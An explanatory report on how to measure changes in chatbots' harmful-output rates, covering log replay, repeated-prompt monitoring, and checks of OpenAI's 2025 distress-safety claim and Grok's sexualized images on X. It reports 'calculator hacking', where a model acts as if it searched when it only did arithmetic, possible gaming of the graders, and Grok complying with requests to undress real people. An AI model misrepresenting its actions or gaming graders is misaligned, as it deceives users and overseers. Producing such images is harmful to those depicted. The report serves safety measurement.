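When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For banned content, predictions from replay were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for predictions from a set of prompts OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before.

Replay was less good at predicting the rates themselves, which were mostly within a factor of two to five of the forecasts. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

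Errors of this size could hide a 25% reduction. A developer evaluating a safety update should therefore compare the replayed rates of the two versions, rather than a replayed rate with a logged one, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. The result may still be rough. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replay showed a 39% fall in violent wrongdoing, close to the actual 36%, but also a 39% fall in nonviolent wrongdoing, where the actual fall was 14%. Chance may explain some of that gap, since the GPT-5.2 sample contained only about 26 cases.

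The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer both its own traffic and GPT-5.2's to find the source of the errors. The difference between GPT-5.4's replayed and real rates on its own traffic measures how well the replay system imitates ChatGPT. The difference between its replayed rates on the two sets of traffic measures the effect of the conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the replay system, which used different software from the live product to generate responses. If the system had imitated ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is still a large change to come from traffic, although it also includes chance variation and the influence of GPT-5.2's earlier replies.

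The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, again mostly because of faults in the replay system. A developer can catch such faults by replaying the old version on its own traffic and checking the result against the logs. Even so, the researchers found that an automated review of replayed responses would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

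The study also compared the week-to-week variation in rates under a single model with the change from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, though the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also edited its system prompts during these deployments, so changing traffic is only one possible cause of the variation within them.

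Some of the variation is counting noise. The GPT-5 sample has 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. At a rate of 40 per 100,000, that is about six harmful outputs a week, so chance alone could easily produce two in one week and ten in another. All 200,000 conversations would contain about 80, with a chance error of 11%, so the rate for a whole deployment would look much steadier than the weekly rate even if nothing had changed. Weekly rates are more reliable for more common misbehavior. At 250 per 100,000, a week would contain about 36 cases, with a chance error of 17%.

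Williams and colleagues also tried replay on coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees and a second model to simulate the tools' responses. When the second model had only the basic conversation, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 12% of the time. When it had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

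Outside researchers can replay public conversations. The study used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic.

### Asking the same prompts repeatedly

Using a fixed set of prompts also holds requests constant, and it requires no access to private logs. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues and records refusals. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and China's DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

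Because the same requests are sent each time, a change in who uses the model cannot explain a jump in refusals. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, and OpenAI had announced neither change.

The abortion figure is based on two newly refused pages, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. To test this, Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to repeat several pages 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. A single answer to a borderline prompt is therefore weak evidence of a change. Repeating every prompt 100 times would solve this, but one run cost $55 for GPT-4.1 and at least $150 for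 GPT-5.

Measurement can also change while the prompts stay the same. AI Watchman detects most refusals by searching for set phrases, and the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. From 15 August they also shortened and retried any page that a model had refused for being too long. These refusals made up 70% of GPT-4.1's total, so the retries alone could have lowered its refusal rate.

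Few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, so these rates don't show how often real users get refusals. A model could refuse more of these pages and still give harmful answers to as many users as before. A developer can measure something closer to real use by saving a random sample of its users' conversations before the update and replaying it at regular intervals. The sample will slowly go out of date as users change, but any jump in its harmful-output rate must come from the model, the replay system or the grader.

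## Checking two public cases: ChatGPT in 2025 and Grok in 2026

Readers outside a company usually see only a headline percentage, with no logs to standardize or replay. They can still check what the company has published:

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Measure | A written definition of harm, and one grader for both periods |
| Denominator | Whether the rate is per response, conversation or user, and whether it covers all traffic or only risky traffic |
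| Series | Daily or weekly figures on both sides of the change, instead of two averages |
| Trend | Where the rate was heading before the change, and whether the change followed a spike |
| Autocorrelation | An interval that allows for runs of good and bad days |
| Other changes | The dates of anything else the company released or restricted around that time |
| Traffic mix | Whether the same kinds of users were asking for the same kinds of things |

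A claim may be true even if some of this is missing. Readers can often calculate how large a problem would have to be to explain the whole result.

### OpenAI's claim of 65% to 80%

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On 27 October it announced that responses falling short of its policies had become 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of evidence:

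| Category | Fall in production traffic | Fall according to clinicians | Failures on hard test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 73% before, 8% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 23% before, 9% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% before, 3% after |

The production figures compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. In the tests, automated graders scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations per category.

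OpenAI also reported that the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, and warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare conversations. But for production traffic it published only one percentage per category, with no daily or weekly series, confidence interval, underlying rate or dates for the two periods. Readers therefore cannot check for a trend or autocorrelation.

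A trend is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If OpenAI used every day from 15 August to 26 October, the midpoints of the two periods were about 36 days apart. If the rate was already falling by 0.2% a day, as in the invented example, the update would have reduced it by about 62% instead of 65%. A trend could explain the full 65% only if the rate had been falling by nearly 3% a day.

Other changes are harder to rule out. Around the same time, OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. For self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The figure may therefore fairly describe the whole product, but it does not isolate the new model's effect.

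Rerouting could also have changed the mix of conversations being measured. OpenAI's mental health figure covers only "challenging conversations", which OpenAI first has to identify. The company estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and says it must accept some false alarms to detect them. Suppose 1,000 such conversations produce 200 bad responses, and rerouting then adds 1,000 milder conversations that produce 40. The failure rate falls 40%, from 20% to 12%, although the model has not improved.

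OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the graders more than to help users. The clinicians' ratings provide a partial check. They showed a smaller improvement over GPT-4o than the automated graders found over the August model, although the improvement over GPT-4o should have been larger if the August model was at least as good as GPT-4o. The automated graders may have been too generous, or the clinicians' conversations may have been harder. Disagreement between clinicians could also have hidden part of the improvement.

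The tests provide the best evidence that the model itself improved, because both versions faced the same conversations. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which favors a newer model. Failures fell by 90% on the new mental health test and 95% on the new emotional reliance test, but by only 44% and 47% on two older self-harm tests.

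The addendum also shows why other harms would make a poor control series. Across nine categories unrelated to distress, failures fell by a median of about a quarter, with changes ranging from a 12% rise for extremism to a 58% fall for sexual exploitation. The update seems to have made the model safer in general, so using hate or violence in the logs as a control would probably understate the update's benefit for distress.

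### Later rates for the same kinds of harm

Williams and colleagues, whose replay study also reports real rates after release, tracked similar categories in 2026. These are their production rates per 100,000 turns, with intervals calculated from the sample sizes that allow only for chance:

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 (0.7 to 3.3) |
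| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | 2.5 (1.7 to 3.9) |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.5) |

Harmful emotional reliance more than doubled from one model to the next, an increase too large for chance to explain. The other two changes could be due to chance, since the GPT-5.2 sample contained only about seven mental health cases and ten self-harm cases.

These rates do not show whether the October 2025 improvement lasted. They come from the "Thinking" models, whereas the October update changed the default model, GPT-5 Instant. They are also percentages of all turns rather than of conversations about distress. Finally, the later study defines failure more narrowly. For example, a response had to encourage harmful dependency to count as a failure, while the October figure included any response that did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines.

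In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The later study found 32.1 harmful responses per 100,000 turns under GPT-5.4. Harmful responses could hardly outnumber messages showing any sign of the problem, so unless people's use of ChatGPT had changed greatly, the two figures are on different scales.

The study also plots weekly rates with error bars for earlier models, so OpenAI can produce the kind of series its October announcement lacked, though it would need much larger samples for harms this rare.

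OpenAI's newer claims of improvement rely on tests. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, without giving the starting rate. A rise from 60% to 90% would remove three-quarters of the failures, while a rise from 20% to 30% would remove only an eighth. In September, OpenAI followed this with a benchmark, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

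Independent tests also suggest that newer models are safer. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But a comparison across model generations cannot isolate the effect of one update in October 2025.

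Taken together, the evidence makes it very likely that the October model handled these conversations better than the August one. The production rate probably fell substantially too, but outsiders cannot tell how precise the 65% and 80% are or how much of the fall came from the model. To estimate that, they would need:

- daily counts of graded and failing responses in each category from 15 August to at least the end of November, with total turns and the number of conversations OpenAI classified as challenging;
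- the same counts for each model, with rerouted conversations marked;
- the dates on which the rerouting, hotlines and break reminders reached users;
- the grader's version history, and human labels for samples from before and after 3 October.

OpenAI could also replay the same conversations through both versions and publish the two failure rates, without releasing any private conversations.

### Counting Grok's images

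Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok's account to undress people in photos. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them, but different outsiders counted them in different ways.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) used a model to label 20,000 images for the nonprofit AI Forensics and counted people in "minimal attire" such as underwear or bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used 525,000 posts to estimate the number of sexualized images of women. It also reported a broader estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that included men and children.

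Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes a 24-hour analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted any sexually suggestive image. TechSpot gives Oh's figure for the share of Grok's images that were sexualized. Indicator reports a count by the detection company Copyleaks, which looked at a set of posts and counted only the images it considered nonconsensual.

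| Estimate | Dates | Share of Grok's images | Images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | Not given |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Not given | About 60 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 41% | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | About 11,400 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | 85% | About 6,700 |

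The dates overlap, so most of the variation must come from the definitions and samples. If Oh's two figures describe the same day, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in total. Conger and colleagues counted 4.4 million images in nine days, or about 20,400 an hour, so Oh probably saw only some of the posts.

X then restricted Grok twice. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, while the Grok app stayed open to everyone, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X saying this applied to all users. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are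 illegal.

### Why the later 3% does not continue the series

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok produced an image. In 1,526 of them (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for sexualized imagery of a real person and Grok complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

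This figure can't validly be compared with Oh's 85% or the 41% in Conger and colleagues' analysis, although doing so would give falls of 96% and 93%. The later study counts conversations instead of images, and a picture of an imaginary woman in a bikini could count as sexualized in January but not in that study.

The grading method also matters. In the later study, a model flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%, and a person then rejected more than 40% of them. The January estimates relied mainly on models, with smaller manual checks. Fontana and colleagues also excluded 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available. If users or X had deleted those images because they were abusive, the true share could have been as high as 5.8%.

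Converting the 3% into images per hour requires knowing how many images Grok was producing. At the early January rate of 20,400 images an hour, 3.05% would be about 620 an hour, and at the rate of 1,400 an hour in the nine days before the surge, about 44.

The number of images probably fell. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image, while only 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained an image made by Grok. This comparison is rough because the first figure counts requests and the second counts finished images. But measuring only the share of images that are sexualized could hide most of a paywall's effect. If the paywall removed 90% of image requests of every kind, it would prevent 90% of the sexualized images and leave their share unchanged.

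### What changed in January

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) comes closest to a consistent comparison. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in the last week of December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, but most of the fall came before X announced the second restriction. X may have switched on the block before announcing it, or the paywall and fading interest may have caused most of the fall.

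The paywall also changed who used the feature. Verified users, who mostly pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterward. If 10% of verified users' images and 65% of everyone else's had shown minimal attire in December, the overall share would have been 53%. Removing the unverified users would then have lowered the overall share to 10% even if Grok had refused no requests. AI Forensics could test for this effect by calculating the December share for verified users alone.

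The spike would also be a problem for an interrupted time series. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and 14 times as many in the next nine. A line fitted to those days would keep rising, so almost any later count would look like a success.

Some of the activity may have moved elsewhere. Conger and colleagues report that in late January Grok's app and website still let people generate sexual images in private. On X, Grok had largely stopped responding to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so the measured drop also depends on whether a grader counts those images.

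Fontana and colleagues plot daily figures, but their series begins a month after the second restriction. They say they cannot determine whether the abuse increased, decreased or stayed the same. The series shows that it continued. With an average of 41 cases among 1,350 image conversations a day, the daily share of cases should fall between 2.1% and 4.0% on about 95% of days if it varies only by chance. Several days were above 4% and one was slightly above 6%, which suggests overdispersion. Nine users accounted for a fifth of all cases, so a few persistent people could have caused much of the variation.

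The public evidence indicates that sexualized images on X fell substantially in January 2026, and that abuse then continued at a lower level. It cannot show how much of the fall each restriction caused, or whether the total fell once private use is included. A proper analysis would need hourly counts from X and xAI of requests, refusals, images and sexualized images under one definition, from at least November 2025 to March 2026. The companies would have to separate paying from nonpaying users, and X from the Grok app and website. They would also have to include deleted posts and give the exact time each restriction took effect.

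Counts by country would be especially useful because X blocked some images only where they are illegal. Countries without that block could serve as a control series for it, though some users might get around the block by disguising their location. The companies or a regulator would have to grade the images, since outside researchers in many countries cannot lawfully receive sexual images of children.

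X announced what it was restricting and when, but has released little that outsiders could use to measure the result. In late 2025 it declined a request for data on Grok that Fontana and colleagues had made under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under that law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

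Regular reporting has a precedent. X now reports every quarter on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator. Quarterly totals would be too coarse for the Grok case, because both restrictions came in the first two weeks of the same quarter.
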